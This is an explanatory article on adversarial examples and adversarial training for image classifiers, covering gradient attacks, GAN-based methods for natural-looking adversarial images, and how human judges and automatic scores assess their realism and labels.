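# Training robust classifiers on natural-looking adversarial examples with generative adversarial methods

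## Adversarial examples, adversarial training and GANs

An image classifier is a program, now almost always a neural network, that gives an image one label from a fixed list, such as the digits 0 to 9 or a thousand kinds of object. A classifier can be right on nearly every ordinary photograph and still fail on images that someone has altered to fool it. The standard defence is to train the classifier on such altered images, and in most of the research the alteration is a faint pattern of noise that means nothing to a person. Since about 2017, a smaller group of researchers has tried to train classifiers on misleading images that also look like real pictures. Their main tool is the generative adversarial network (GAN), in which one neural network makes images while a second learns to tell them from real ones.

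### A small change to every pixel

An adversarial example is an input designed to make a classifier give a wrong answer. At first, researchers did not understand why such inputs exist so close to ordinary images. *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* (Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy, 2014) offered an explanation that requires only a linear classifier and simple arithmetic.

MNIST is a standard test collection of images of handwritten digits. Each image has 28 × 28 = 784 pixels, with values from 0 (blank) to 1 (full ink). A linear classifier multiplies each pixel value by a weight, adds the products to get a score, and compares the score with a threshold. Suppose that every weight is either 0.01 or −0.01, and that an attacker may change each pixel by 0.1. To lower the score, the attacker lightens the pixels with positive weights and darkens those with negative weights. Each change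 lowers the score by 0.1 × 0.01 = 0.001, so together they lower it by 784 × 0.001 = 0.784.

Random noise of the same strength shifts the score far less. If a coin toss decided the direction of each pixel's change, the shifts would mostly cancel, leaving a typical total of about 0.028, which is 28 times smaller. The worst-case shift is ε × m × n, where ε is the change per pixel, m the average size of a weight and n the number of pixels, so it grows with the number of pixels even if no single pixel changes more than before. A colour photograph of 224 by 224 pixels consists of 150,528 numbers. With weights of the same size, changing each number by about 0.0005 would give the same shift of 0.784. That change is well below the smallest brightness step (1/255) that an 8-bit image file can record.

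A deep network has no single weight for each pixel, so Goodfellow and colleagues used the gradient of the loss, a number that training lowers and that is large when the classifier is wrong. The gradient measures how fast the loss rises as each pixel changes. Their fast gradient sign method moves every pixel by ε in whichever direction raises the loss. On MNIST with ε = 0.25, this single step made a simple linear classifier misclassify 99.9% of the altered images. A maxout network, which is deeper, misclassified 89.4% of them, with an average confidence of 97.6%.

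The linear explanation is less certain for the failures of deep networks. *Computing Linear Restrictions of Neural Networks* (2019) tested its main assumption, that a network behaves linearly near an image, and found the opposite. An image and its fast-gradient version lie in different linear pieces of the network, and the network is more non-linear in the adversarial direction than in a random one. The calculation above is exact for a linear classifier. It also motivates an attack that works on deep networks and needs little computation, but why it works on them is still open to dispute.

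### Adversarial training and projected gradient descent

Adversarial training means training a classifier on adversarial examples generated against its current parameters. In an early version, Goodfellow and colleagues gave equal weight to the loss on clean images and the loss on fast-gradient versions of them. This reduced a maxout network's error on attacked MNIST digits from 89.4% to 17.9%. Control networks trained with random noise of the same strength still misclassified 86.2% or 90.4% of attacked digits, depending on the kind of noise, so the benefit evidently came from perturbing images in the direction that most increases the loss.

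Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, put the idea into the form that most later work takes as its starting point:

$$\min_{\theta}\ \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\Big[\max_{\delta\in S} L(\theta,\,x+\delta,\,y)\Big]$$

Here θ stands for the classifier's weights, x for an image, y for its label, δ for a change to the pixels and L for the loss. The inner maximum is the attack, which finds the permitted change that makes the loss highest. The outer minimum is the training, which finds the weights that minimize the average of this worst-case loss over the data.

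The set S of permitted changes is usually a norm ball, meaning all changes of size at most ε. Size can be measured as the largest change to any one pixel (the max norm, ℓ∞), the Euclidean distance (ℓ2) or the number of pixels changed (ℓ0). *Algorithms for Adversarially Robust Deep Learning* (Robey, 2024) uses max-norm limits of 0.3 on MNIST and 8/255, about 0.03, on CIFAR-10, a collection of small colour photographs in ten classes.

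Nobody can solve the inner maximum exactly for a deep network. The common approximation is projected gradient descent (PGD), which runs as follows when the ball uses the max norm:

1. Add a random change from inside the ball to the original image.
2. Compute the gradient of the loss and move each pixel a small step in the direction that raises the loss.
3. Reset any pixel that has strayed more than ε from its original value to the edge of the permitted range (this is the projection), then go back to step 2.

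After a set number of rounds, the classifier takes a normal training step on the altered image with the original label, and the next attack targets the updated weights.

Mądry and colleagues tested how close PGD comes to the true maximum by restarting it from 100,000 random points around each of several images. The runs ended at many different altered images, but nearly all had similar final losses. The researchers conjectured that no other gradient-based attack would do much better, but acknowledged that isolated points with higher loss could exist. Their best MNIST network was more than 89% accurate against the strongest attacks they tried, and their CIFAR-10 network was 46% accurate.

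### What the norm ball leaves out

The formula keeps the label y fixed while the pixels change. This is valid only if every change within the ball is label-preserving, meaning that people would still assign the image to its original class. Matyasko and Chau (2018), in *Improved Network Robustness with Adversary Critic*, argued that this causes problems whether the ball is small or large. With a small ball, the trained classifier resists small changes, but the remaining adversarial examples are still "semantically meaningless" because a person looking at one cannot see why the classifier went wrong. With a large ball, the change may turn the image into one of another class, and training then penalizes the classifier for a correct answer.

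Matyasko and Chau argued the second point without measuring it, but some arithmetic supports it. When pixel values run from 0 to 1 and ε is 0.5 in the max norm, the ball around every image contains the same flat grey square, so no classifier can label that square correctly for all of them. Euclidean distance has a different weakness, because a ball large enough to include a harmless change can also include one that changes the label. Changing all 784 pixels of an MNIST digit by 0.25 gives a distance of 7, and Goodfellow and colleagues note that people read such digits without difficulty. Inking, say, ten blank pixels across the top of a 1 turns it into a 7, but gives a distance of only about 3.2.

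Matyasko and Chau also use the 1 and the 7 to illustrate the behavior they want. They think a robust classifier should switch from 1 to 7 when the top stroke appears and back to 1 when it disappears, so that whatever confuses the network would also confuse a person.

Their claim that the remaining mistakes are meaningless is too sweeping, however. Yin, Kolouri and Rohde (2019), in *GAT*, cite several studies in which attacks on classifiers given ordinary adversarial training made visible features of the target class appear in the image. Norm-ball training evidently makes a classifier's mistakes somewhat easier for people to understand. Mądry and colleagues, who introduced the min-max formula, did not regard the norm ball as final either, and named better measures of perceptual similarity as an important direction for research.

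In *Robustness and Generalization via Generative Adversarial Training*, Poursaeed, Jiang and colleagues (2021) argue that a classifier trained on pixel noise stays vulnerable to changes in colour, pose or viewpoint, because the noise doesn't alter the content of the image. Such a classifier also tends to lose accuracy on clean images. They suspect the cause is that the training examples cover only a small part of the realistic images on or near the "manifold of natural images".

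That phrase, or "data manifold", recurs throughout this literature. With 256 grey levels per pixel, there are about 10^1888 possible images of MNIST size, and nearly all of them look like static. The data manifold is the small part of this space in which natural images lie. In mathematics, a manifold is roughly a smooth surface, possibly of many dimensions, inside a larger space. Researchers picture natural images as forming such a surface and adversarial noise as pushing an image off it. Poursaeed and colleagues do not formally define the manifold, and nobody can write down the surface for real photographs. Researchers can instead train a network whose outputs resemble natural images and treat the set of its outputs as a stand-in.

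### Generative adversarial networks

The GAN is one way of training such a network. Goodfellow, Pouget-Abadie and colleagues (2014), in *Generative Adversarial Nets*, proposed training two networks together. The generator G turns a latent code z, a list of random numbers, into an image G(z). The discriminator D takes an image and returns a number between 0 and 1, its estimate of the probability that the image came from the real data. Both train on a single objective:

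$$\min_{G}\max_{D}\ \mathbb{E}_{x}\big[\log D(x)\big]+\mathbb{E}_{z}\big[\log\big(1-D(G(z))\big)\big]$$

The first term is high when the discriminator D gives real images x a probability near 1, and the second is high when D gives generated images a probability near 0. Training the discriminator raises the sum of the two terms, and training the generator lowers it. The generator affects only the second term, which it lowers by producing images that D rates as real. If D returns 0.9 for every real image and 0.1 for every generated one, the sum is about −0.21. If D cannot tell them apart and returns 0.5 for every image, the sum is about −1.39. In theory, the game's solution is this second case, in which the generator reproduces the distribution of the real data.

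The *NIPS 2016 Tutorial* (2017) on GANs explains that the game is sure to reach its solution if each player can adjust its function directly, but real training adjusts the weights of two networks of limited size. A common problem arises early in training, when the generated images are still poor and the discriminator easily tells them from real ones. Its output on generated images is then close to 0 whatever the generator does, so a small change to the generator hardly alters the objective, and the generator receives almost no gradient. The generator is often trained to minimise −log D(G(z)) instead, which gives a stronger gradient in this situation.

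A more thorough repair changes what the second network measures. *How Generative Models Generate* (Chen, 2026) traces the difficulty to the distance between real and generated data that the original game implies. This distance stops being informative once the two no longer overlap. For example, if all the real data sit at the number 0 and all the generated data at the number d, the Jensen-Shannon divergence, which the original game approximately minimises, is the same for d = 10 as for d = 1. It therefore doesn't show that moving closer would help. The Wasserstein-1 distance is the least average distance the generated data would have to move to match the real data. In this example it equals d, so it shrinks steadily as the generator improves.

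The Wasserstein GAN estimates this second distance with a network called a critic. The critic returns any real number instead of a probability, and it is trained to widen the gap between its average score on real images and its average score on generated ones. Without a constraint, it could widen the gap indefinitely by scaling up all its scores. A Lipschitz condition prevents this by requiring that the score change no faster than the image does. A later version encourages the critic to meet this condition by adding a gradient penalty to its loss, which controls how steeply the scores change. Because the score keeps a usable slope even when real and generated images are far apart, the generator still receives a training signal where the original discriminator would have given it almost none, and training tends to be steadier.

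In work on robust classifiers, "critic" also commonly means a discriminator that distinguishes adversarial examples from real data. Such a critic need not use the Wasserstein distance.

### Three roles, and three methods with one name

The min-max formula of adversarial training has two roles: a classifier that trains to label images correctly, and a source of images that the classifier gets wrong. The source may be a trained generator or a fixed procedure such as PGD. GANs add a third role, a discriminator that learns to tell the resulting images from real data and whose output is used to train one of the other two. In some schemes, this output constrains the source to produce images that both mislead the classifier and pass for real. In the defence of Matyasko and Chau, it constrains the classifier's weights so that attacks on the classifier yield images typical of the target class. Semi-supervised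 GANs, which use unlabelled images to help a classifier learn, can have much the same structure but a different purpose.

Three quite different methods share the abbreviation GAT, so it is safer to identify them by their authors' names. None of them trains all three roles together. The oldest, *Generative Adversarial Trainer* (Lee, Han and Lee, 2017), trains a generator alongside the classifier. The generator receives the gradient for an image and turns it into a perturbation that lowers the classifier's probability for the right label. A penalty keeps the perturbation small, but no network checks whether the result looks real.

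Yin and colleagues (ICLR 2020) train one detector per class, without a generator network, to distinguish clean images of that class from PGD-perturbed images of all other classes. At test time, a classifier predicts a label, and the detector for that label accepts or rejects the image.

The method of Poursaeed and colleagues comes closest to the idea of natural-looking examples. It uses a pretrained StyleGAN, a GAN with separate internal variables for an image's broad style and its fine detail. The attack adjusts these variables, usually in 2 to 10 steps, until the classifier misclassifies the generated image. The classifier then trains on equal numbers of clean and altered images.

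## Deciding what counts as natural-looking and checking it with people

Poursaeed and colleagues adjust StyleGAN's internal variables until a classifier errs, without limiting how much the pixels can change from the original image. A norm ball sets such a limit, which gives researchers a reason, though sometimes a poor one, to keep the original label for the new image. Without that limit, someone has to check what the new image shows and whether it looks real. Researchers differ on how much checking they require.

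### Three conditions and three definitions

Three conditions are in play, and an image can meet some of them without the others:

- The classifier gives a wrong answer.
- People agree on the true label.
- The image passes for real data.

Static has no true label, so a classifier that labels it a 3 hasn't misclassified it. A crayon drawing of a bicycle has an obvious label, but nobody would mistake it for a photograph. A sharp picture of a dog that is half husky and half wolf may look entirely real even though people disagree about its label.

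The loosest definition of an adversarial example doesn't require the image to look realistic. *Fundamental Tradeoffs between Invariance and Sensitivity to Adversarial Perturbations* (Tramèr, Behrmann and colleagues, 2020) defines it as an image x for which f(x) ≠ O(x), where f(x) is the classifier's label and O(x) is the label people would give. Images that people cannot label go in a separate "garbage class".

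*Unrestricted Adversarial Examples* (Brown, Carlini and colleagues, 2018) proposed a contest between defenders and attackers. Defenders submit a classifier that answers "bird" or "bicycle" or abstains. Attackers receive its code and weights and look for any image that is unmistakably one of the two but is classified as the other. One such image breaks the defence, and the first defence to survive 90 days wins half the prize pool. To stop a classifier from always abstaining, the rules require correct answers on at least 80% of a private set of clean images.

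The contest rules are narrower than the definition. The bird or bicycle must fill at least half the image, with no part hidden or cut off. It can't be a toy or a drawing, but a photorealistic rendering is acceptable. These restrictions make it easier for judges to agree, but they exclude the half-hidden bicycles that a classifier would have to recognize on a real street.

Fazlija, Zühlke and colleagues (2025), in *SCOOTER*, give a more formal definition that adds a condition on appearance. They start from an original image x that the classifier labels correctly, and from an alteration that no pixel norm limits. The altered image x′ is an unrestricted adversarial example if:

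1. people most often give x′ the same label as x;
2. the classifier gives x′ a different label;
3. |E[R(x′)] − E[R(x)]| ≤ Δ, where R is a person's rating of how modified an image looks, E is the average and Δ is a chosen tolerance.

An altered picture is compared with the collection its original came from, not with an ideal photograph. ImageNet, a large collection of photographs in a thousand classes, contains many old pictures with low resolution and odd lighting, so an altered picture with the same flaws should count as natural-looking. The definition excludes images that a generator makes from a random latent code, because they have no original. Much of the GAN work therefore falls outside it.

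A stricter alternative demands that the image pass for a real photograph or scan, whatever collection it came from.

The definitions disagree about an MNIST 4 with a grey smudge in one corner, which everyone reads as a 4 and a classifier labels as a 9. It counts as natural-looking under the loose definition, and also under one that requires realism if the smudge looks like ink on paper. Fazlija and colleagues' definition probably excludes it, since MNIST digits are clean and a viewer who knows them would rate the smudged one as modified. The same image would qualify under their definition if the originals were scans of dirty envelopes.

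A classifier might label a photograph of a bird and a teapot on a branch as a bicycle. The photograph meets the loose definition as long as people agree on the label "bird", which they may not if "teapot" is also an option. The definition of Fazlija and colleagues covers only altered images, so it doesn't apply if a photographer really put the teapot there. If an attacker pasted it in, the ratings decide whether the image meets that definition. The genuine photograph should meet a demand for realism, but a viewer might reject it because teapots do not sit on branches. The question "Does this look real?" can refer to the pixels or the scene, so a test has to specify which.

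An unrestricted adversarial example need not be close to any existing image, so its true label has to come from something other than an original image. It is also natural-looking if people cannot reliably tell it from real images of the same kind.

### Whether the classifier should resist the change or follow it

Suppose someone gradually erases the top stroke of a handwritten 7. While the stroke is faint, people still read a 7, so a classifier that switches to 1 is wrong, and training on the image with the label 7 corrects it. Once the stroke is gone, people read a 1, so training with the label 7 would teach the classifier an error. In between, people disagree about the digit, and either label could be wrong.

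Researchers want a classifier to learn to keep its prediction the same on label-preserving examples. If the change would lead people to put the example in a different class, making it label-changing, the prediction should change too, as Matyasko and Chau want.

An adversarial example that keeps its true label is easy to confuse with an image whose true label has changed, because both look like real digits and both change the classifier's answer. An attack that starts from a 7 and seeks any realistic image that the classifier does not label as 7 can succeed by erasing the top stroke. The result is an ordinary 1, so a discriminator trained only to separate real images from generated ones will not penalise it. The label therefore needs a separate check from realism.

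Tramèr and colleagues studied what happens when a defence ignores this. They call a classifier too sensitive if its answer changes when the true label has not, as with the usual adversarial example, and too invariant if its answer stays the same when the true label has changed. They argue that a norm ball of any size allows one failure or the other whenever a change that alters the label, such as the stroke that turns a 1 into a 7, is smaller than some harmless change.

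They prove that finding a distance that solves the problem is as hard as the original classification task. If images of the same class were always closer together than images of different classes, one could classify any image by its nearest labelled neighbour. The same reasoning suggests a limit on GAN-based methods, because an automatic check that was always right about whether a generated image had kept its label would already be the classifier that researchers are trying to build.

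Tramèr and colleagues wrote a program that tries to turn a test digit into another digit with as little change as possible. It searches the training images of other classes, shifts and rotates them slightly to line them up with the test digit, and changes the digit to look more like the closest match. In one case it turned a 3 into a 5 by changing 20 pixels. Forty people then labelled 100 digits each, half of them unaltered, and the researchers counted an alteration as successful if at least 70% agreed on a new label. One version of the program, which changes few pixels, succeeded on 55 of 100 digits. Another, which may change every pixel by up to 0.4, succeeded on 37 of 100. One of the researchers, editing digits by hand within the same 0.4 limit, succeeded on 88%.

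They tested these images on a classifier with a mathematical proof that, for 87% of test digits, no change of up to 0.4 per pixel could alter its answer. On the program's 100 images within that limit, the classifier's answers matched the original labels 96% of the time but people's labels only 63% of the time. On the hand-edited digits, it agreed with people 12% of the time, about as often as random guessing among ten digits would. The proof was correct that the answer would stay the same, but on many of these images the answer should have changed.

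Undefended classifiers agreed with people more often than defended ones. On the successful images with few changed pixels, an undefended network agreed with people 80% of the time, while five defended networks did so between 27% and 58% of the time. When every pixel could change by 0.3, agreement was 33% for the undefended network and 0% for one trained with PGD, although these percentages are based on only about 21 images.

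All of this evidence comes from MNIST, where researchers can train for very large norm balls. For photographs, Tramèr and colleagues give examples rather than measurements, such as a change of 16/255 per pixel that makes a cat look like a shower curtain. The danger of changing what an image appears to show is probably smaller at the usual limit of 8/255, but it is fully present again when a generator can change the image without limit.

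### How to ask people

Judges should answer separate questions about an image's label and its realism. For the label, they should see the image without the original or the intended answer, and choose from all the classes plus "unclear". They should also label some unaltered images, to measure how much people agree when nothing has been changed. In the test by Tramèr and colleagues, the judges all agreed on the label for 98 of 100 unaltered digits, so disagreement about the altered ones came almost entirely from the alterations.

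Brown and colleagues use a stricter rule than 70% agreement. Every judge on a panel of at least three must answer "definitely yes" for one class and "definitely no" for the other, and must also be confident that no other judge would disagree. Unanimity becomes harder to reach as the number of judges grows. If each judge independently reads an image correctly 95% of the time, three judges will all be right for 86% of images, ten for 60% and forty for only 13%. The unanimity rule therefore suits a small panel that must keep doubtful images out of a contest, but a percentage rule is better for a large panel.

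For realism, Zhou, Gordon and colleagues (2019), in *HYPE*, developed a standard test. Each judge sees 50 real and 50 generated images, one at a time and without a time limit, and calls each one real or fake. Zhou and colleagues tell judges about the even split, so that all of them start from the same expectation. The score is the share of wrong answers. Guessing gives 50%, and a higher score means that people found the generated images more convincing than the real ones. (In a label question with ten digits, guessing gives 10% agreement.)

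Other test designs make the numbers hard to compare. *AUV-Fusion* (2025), on attacks against shopping recommendations, describes a test in which 100 volunteers saw 50 pairs of images, each with an original and an altered image, for five seconds a pair. Changes should be easier to spot side by side than in a single image. In *Transferable Attack against Face Swapping in an Extended Space* (2026), judges saw each image for two seconds and rated its artefacts from 1 to 5. These times may be long enough, since Zhou and colleagues found in a timed version of their test that people needed about 0.36 seconds to tell StyleGAN's most convincing high-resolution faces from real ones. However, a faint edit in one corner of a photograph may take longer to find.

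Careless judges push accuracy on a real-or-fake test towards 50%, which is the result an attacker wants, so the test needs a way to exclude them. Zhou and colleagues admit only people who correctly classify at least 65% of the real images and at least 65% of the fake ones in a trial set. They estimate that a person who guesses has a one-in-a-thousand chance of passing, and they pay judges for each correct answer.

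The number of answers sets the precision. If people confirm the intended label in 80 of 100 answers, the 95% margin of error is roughly

$$1.96\sqrt{\frac{0.8\times 0.2}{100}}\approx 0.078,$$

or about 8 percentage points either way. The true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 72% to 88%. Halving the margin takes four times as many answers. For a classifier trained on such images, this is the difference between 12% and 28% wrong labels.

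The formula assumes that the answers are independent, which they are not if the same few people give all of them. Zhou and colleagues collected 3,000 answers from 30 judges for each GAN. The formula would give a margin of 1.8 points for a score near 50%, but when they resampled whole judges instead of single answers, the margin was about 2.5 points.

A score near chance also does not prove that judges cannot tell real examples from fake ones. If they get 55 of 100 answers right, the margin of error is almost 10 points, so the result is compatible with both guessing and a true rate of 64%.

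### Seven attacks put to the test

Fazlija and colleagues designed their study around this last problem. They set a tolerance in advance, 0.2 points on a scale from −2 ("definitely modified") to +2 ("definitely real"), and called an attack imperceptible only if the data ruled out a larger gap in either direction between the ratings of real and altered images. To choose the tolerance, they repeatedly drew groups of 50 participants from their first three experiments and measured how much the average rating of real images varied.

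Participants first took a colour-blindness test and then had to pick out the modified image in at least five of six pairs. Those who passed rated 50 real and 50 modified images, one at a time, along with six attention checks. Three of the checks were obviously corrupted pictures, and the other three were pictures with a written instruction to choose a particular answer. Anyone who failed two of the six checks was excluded. The study was completed by 346 people, each of whom rated images from one attack.

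The real images came from a hand-checked set of 2,966 ImageNet photographs. The target was a ResNet-50, a widely used image classifier, adversarially trained with a limit of 4/255. Three of the six attacks change colours, and the other three use a diffusion model, which generates images by removing noise step by step.

| Attack | Method | Success against the classifier | Mean rating, real | Mean rating, altered | Gap |
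|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SemAdv | shifts all colours together | 14% | 0.92 | −1.06 | 1.98 |
| cAdv | recolours some regions | 31% | 0.92 | −1.67 | 2.59 |
| NCF | recolours regions with colours typical of their content | 92% | 1.03 | −1.69 | 2.72 |
| DiffAttack | diffusion model | 45% | 1.00 | −1.39 | 2.39 |
| AdvPP | diffusion model | 8% | 0.59 | −0.52 | 1.11 |
| ACA | diffusion model | 43% | 0.72 | −1.16 | 1.87 |

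No attack came close to the tolerance of 0.2, even though several came from papers that described their images as imperceptible. A seventh study, with 50 more participants, tested an attack designed to transfer between classifiers and still found a gap of 1.0.

NCF was the most effective attack and the easiest to notice. The two hardest to notice, AdvPP and the seventh attack, fooled the classifier in only 8% and 4% of attempts. Seven attacks are too few to establish a rule, but the pattern suggests that more effective attacks tend to be easier to notice. That would matter for training, which needs many examples that both fool the classifier and look natural.

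People would probably notice such images less often in daily life than they did in this study. Participants knew they were looking for modifications, had just practised finding them and could compete for a place on a leaderboard. Fazlija and colleagues also suspect that the attacks had to make cruder changes to fool their robust classifier than they would have needed to fool an ordinary one. None of the attacks is built on a GAN, so the ratings do not directly measure GAN-made examples.

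A more serious gap is that the study tested only how real the images looked. It never asked participants what the images showed, although the definition requires that people give the altered image its original label. This matters most for ACA, whose outputs the researchers describe as new images that only vaguely resemble the originals. Some of its successful attacks may be images whose true label had changed or become unclear.

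Averaging also allows a few bad images. If 95% of an attack's images were rated 0.9, the same as the originals, and 5% got the lowest possible rating, the average would fall by only 0.145, which is within the tolerance.

### What automatic scores miss

A study of this kind costs about £215 per attack, and researchers often rely on automatic scores instead. The best known is the Fréchet Inception Distance (FID). It feeds a set of real images and a set of generated ones through Inception-v3, a network trained on ImageNet, and records the features, a list of numbers that the network computes for each image. It then compares the two sets of features:

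$$\mathrm{FID}=\lVert\mu_r-\mu_g\rVert^2+\mathrm{Tr}\big(\Sigma_r+\Sigma_g-2(\Sigma_r\Sigma_g)^{1/2}\big)$$

Here μ is the average feature list of the real (r) or generated (g) images, and Σ describes how the features vary together. With a single feature, the formula reduces to the squared difference between the averages plus the squared difference between the standard deviations. Lower scores are better.

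FID measures a whole set of images, so it cannot identify individual bad images. It also does not depend on the intended labels. If an attack turned some 7s into perfect 1s and the same number of 1s into perfect 7s, the score would hardly change, even though all of those images would be mislabeled.

FID does not reliably match human judgement of realism. Across six sets of generated faces, Zhou and colleagues found a rank correlation of −0.029 between FID and their human scores, where perfect agreement would be −1. On one collection of small face images, StyleGAN had a far worse FID than an older network, ProGAN (131.7 against 2.5), but its images fooled people more often (50.7% against 40.3%).

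FID and human judgments disagree partly because FID worsens when images lose variety, a loss that a person judging one face at a time can hardly notice. For example, restricting StyleGAN to latent codes near the average gives more convincing faces with less variety. On high-resolution faces, this raised the human error rate from 19.0% to 27.6% while FID worsened from 4.4 to 13.8.

Fazlija and colleagues report an even sharper conflict, using Fréchet distances computed with features from a newer network, DINOv2. NCF had the best score, 147, although people found its images the least convincing, and AdvPP had the worst, 1,865, although people found its images the most convincing. Sample size may explain much of this, because the Fréchet distance tends to be too high for small sets of images, and AdvPP produced only about 240 successful images, compared with more than 2,700 for NCF. Kernel distance,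 a related score that Zhou and colleagues describe as independent of sample size, ranks SemAdv and AdvPP as the top two, as do the average ratings of the altered images, but it still ranks NCF third of six.

Scores that compare each altered image with its original do little better. Fazlija and colleagues tried 15 of them, and the most consistent, TOPIQ, had a rank correlation with human ratings of 0.46 for SemAdv but close to zero for cAdv. They also had GPT-4o, an OpenAI model that accepts images, rate the images on the same scale as people. It recognised 89% to 95% of the altered images from four attacks, but only 61% from ACA and 29% from AdvPP, which people also found hardest.

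A network trained on human ratings does somewhat better. The review *Pros and Cons of GAN Evaluation Measures* (2021) cites one that predicted people's realism scores with 66% accuracy, the same rate at which people agreed with one another. According to the review, human tests are more reliable than automatic scores but impractical for monitoring a network during training. A training run may use many thousands of adversarial examples, so a generator or critic has to replace human judges during the run, and people can check only a sample of the results.

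## Making adversarial examples with a GAN

Between 2017 and 2019, researchers developed three ways to use a GAN to make images that a given classifier mislabels. An attacker can search the latent codes of a trained GAN, train a network that outputs a perturbation, or retrain the generator. The classifier stays fixed in all three methods. Most newer attacks use diffusion models, but they still have some of the problems that the GAN attacks revealed.

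### Searching the latent codes of a finished GAN

An attacker who has a finished GAN can look for latent codes whose images the classifier gets wrong. Zhao, Dua and Singh (2017), in *Generating Natural Adversarial Examples*, start from an existing image x and look for the nearest such code:

1. Train a Wasserstein GAN on unlabelled images. For MNIST, each latent code has 64 numbers.
2. Train another network, the inverter I, to turn an image into a code. Its loss is low if the generator turns I(x) back into something close to x, and if the inverter recovers the codes of generated images.
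3. Draw random codes close to I(x), generate their images and show these to the classifier.
4. If the classifier's answer never changes, search a little further out. Otherwise, keep the image whose code is closest to I(x).

In symbols, with G for the generator and f for the classifier, the search looks for

$$z^*=\arg\min_{z}\ \lVert z-I(x)\rVert\quad\text{subject to}\quad f(G(z))\neq f(x).$$

This search needs only the classifier's predictions, so it works on a random forest, which combines the votes of many decision trees and has no gradients to follow. Zhao and colleagues also applied it to Google Translate, using a generator that produces sentences.

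The search takes a lot of computation because each round widens the range by only 0.01 and draws 5,000 codes. For LeNet, an early neural network for reading digits, the answer changed at an average distance of 1.61. At these settings, reaching that distance would take about 160 rounds and 800,000 generated images for a single adversarial example. A version that starts with a wide range and then narrows it was about four times as fast.

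The formula compares two of the classifier's predictions and does not use the true label. The search can therefore run on unlabelled images, but the new prediction may be correct. To change a classifier's prediction from "church" to "tower", the search sharpened roofs, narrowed buildings or turned a tree into a tower, and in that last case the image does contain a tower. To make LeNet classify a 5 as a 3, the search dimmed the vertical stroke, which might lead some people to read a 3 as well. Zhao and colleagues acknowledge that they assume a small move in latent space preserves the class, and that larger moves sometimes changed it.

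Their test with people was a small pilot, with 20 original digits and 13 responses to each question. The altered digits looked handwritten in 88% of answers when the target was the random forest and in 71% when it was LeNet. People judged how natural the digits looked and which was closer to the original, but they were not asked which digit they saw.

Fooling LeNet took larger moves in latent space than fooling the less accurate random forest (1.61 against 1.24 on average). Zhao and colleagues therefore propose this distance as a measure of robustness, and found that it rose with test accuracy across 80 classifiers. They measured that accuracy on clean images, so whether the distance also predicts robust accuracy remains open. The method is most useful for examining how a classifier behaves around a particular image, especially if the classifier's gradients are unavailable. It is too slow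 to supply training data, and it doesn't preserve labels reliably enough.

Song, Kushman and colleagues (2018), in *Constructing Unrestricted Adversarial Examples with Generative Models*, do without the original image. They use an auxiliary-classifier GAN, whose generator receives a class label along with the latent code. Besides the usual discriminator, this GAN has an auxiliary classifier that learns to name the class of real and generated images. The attacker chooses an intended class, say 3, and a wrong class, say 8, then draws a random code z⁰ and adjusts it by gradient descent to lower the loss

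$$L=L_{\text{fool}}+\lambda_1 L_{\text{near}}+\lambda_2 L_{\text{label}}.$$

The weights λ₁ and λ₂ set the balance between three terms:

- L_fool is −log p, where p is the target classifier's probability for the wrong class. It is low when the target classifier gives the wrong answer.
- L_near is the average amount by which the numbers in the code have moved beyond a limit ε from their starting values. It is zero if none has moved by more than ε, which was 0.1 for MNIST. Without this term, the search might end at the same image every time.
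- L_label is −log q, where q is the auxiliary classifier's probability for the intended class. It is low when the auxiliary classifier still recognises that class.

After 100 to 500 steps, the attacker checks whether the target classifier is fooled and, if not, starts again from a new random code.

The auxiliary classifier stands in for a person who checks the label. Song and colleagues hope that it makes different mistakes from the target classifier. In their MNIST experiments, however, they set its weight λ₂ to 0, so it had no effect on the search and the label depended entirely on how well the generator had learned its classes. They set λ₂ to 100 for SVHN, a collection of photographed house numbers, and for CelebA, a collection of celebrity faces that they divided into women and men. Even when the auxiliary classifier is used, *AT-GAN* (2019) points out that it can recognise an image that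 a person would find unrealistic.

Five workers therefore checked each image by choosing a label or "no class", and the majority decided. Song and colleagues attacked two MNIST classifiers that come with mathematical guarantees against small changes. The stronger guarantee covers 94.2% of test digits for any change of up to 0.1 per pixel. The majority label matched the intended one for 86.6% of the generated images that fooled one classifier and 88.8% of those that fooled the other. The guarantees still hold, because they cover only small changes to existing images.

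The wrong labels were unevenly spread. People judged only 48.3% and 57.3% of the intended 1s to be 1s, so a classifier trained on these images would have received wrong labels for about half of them. In targeted attacks on adversarially trained classifiers, people gave the intended label to 85.2% of the images for MNIST, 84.2% for SVHN and 91.1% for CelebA. Song and colleagues call these figures success rates, but the figures cover only images that had already fooled the classifier, so they exclude failed searches.

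When people saw a generated digit beside a real one, they identified the generated one 76.8% and 78.2% of the time for the two classifiers with robustness guarantees. They identified PGD images with enough noise to fool the same classifiers about equally often 92.9% and 87.6% of the time. Guessing would give 50%, so the generated digits looked more realistic than the noisy PGD images, but people could still usually tell them from real digits.

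Song and colleagues also explain why the classifier should usually be the one at fault when it disagrees with the generator. A generator turns a short code into a large image, while a classifier turns a large image into a few scores. They prove an upper limit on how much, on average, a small change to the input of a random linear map can change its output, and this limit is lower for short inputs and long outputs. They assume that networks behave similarly, so that a small change to the code would seldom alter what the image shows but could still alter the classifier's scores. Their proof requires independent weights, which trained networks do not have, and the trouble with the 1s shows that generators can get labels wrong.

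The mistakes Song and colleagues found were fairly specific to one classifier. They collected MNIST images that fooled Mądry and colleagues' adversarially trained network and that people had confirmed as valid. The same network without adversarial training labelled 95.1% of them correctly, and an ordinary ResNet 92.7%. Examples for adversarial training therefore need to keep targeting the classifier being trained as it changes. Song's search can do this because it starts afresh for every image. It suits an attacker who has the classifier's gradients and needs a modest number of new images whose intended classes are known.

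### Training a network to output the perturbation

A search starts from scratch for each example, whereas a trained network can reuse what it has learned. AdvGAN, which Xiao, Li and colleagues (2018) introduced in *Generating Adversarial Examples with Adversarial Networks*, trains a generator that receives an image x and returns a perturbation G(x). The sum x + G(x) then goes to both a discriminator and the target classifier. The loss has three terms:

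$$L=L_{\text{adv}}+\alpha L_{\text{GAN}}+\beta L_{\text{hinge}}$$

- L_adv is low when the classifier assigns the altered image to the wrong class that the attacker has chosen.
- L_GAN is the ordinary GAN objective, with altered images in place of generated ones.
- L_hinge is the average of max(0, ‖G(x)‖₂ − c), where c is a chosen limit. If c is 2, a perturbation of length 2.5 costs 0.5, and one of length 1.9 costs nothing.

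The weights α and β set the balance between the loss terms. The attacker needs access to the classifier only while the generator trains. Afterwards, the generator makes 1,000 adversarial examples in less than 0.01 seconds, excluding training time. The fast gradient sign method takes 0.06 seconds, and an attack that optimises each image separately takes more than three hours.

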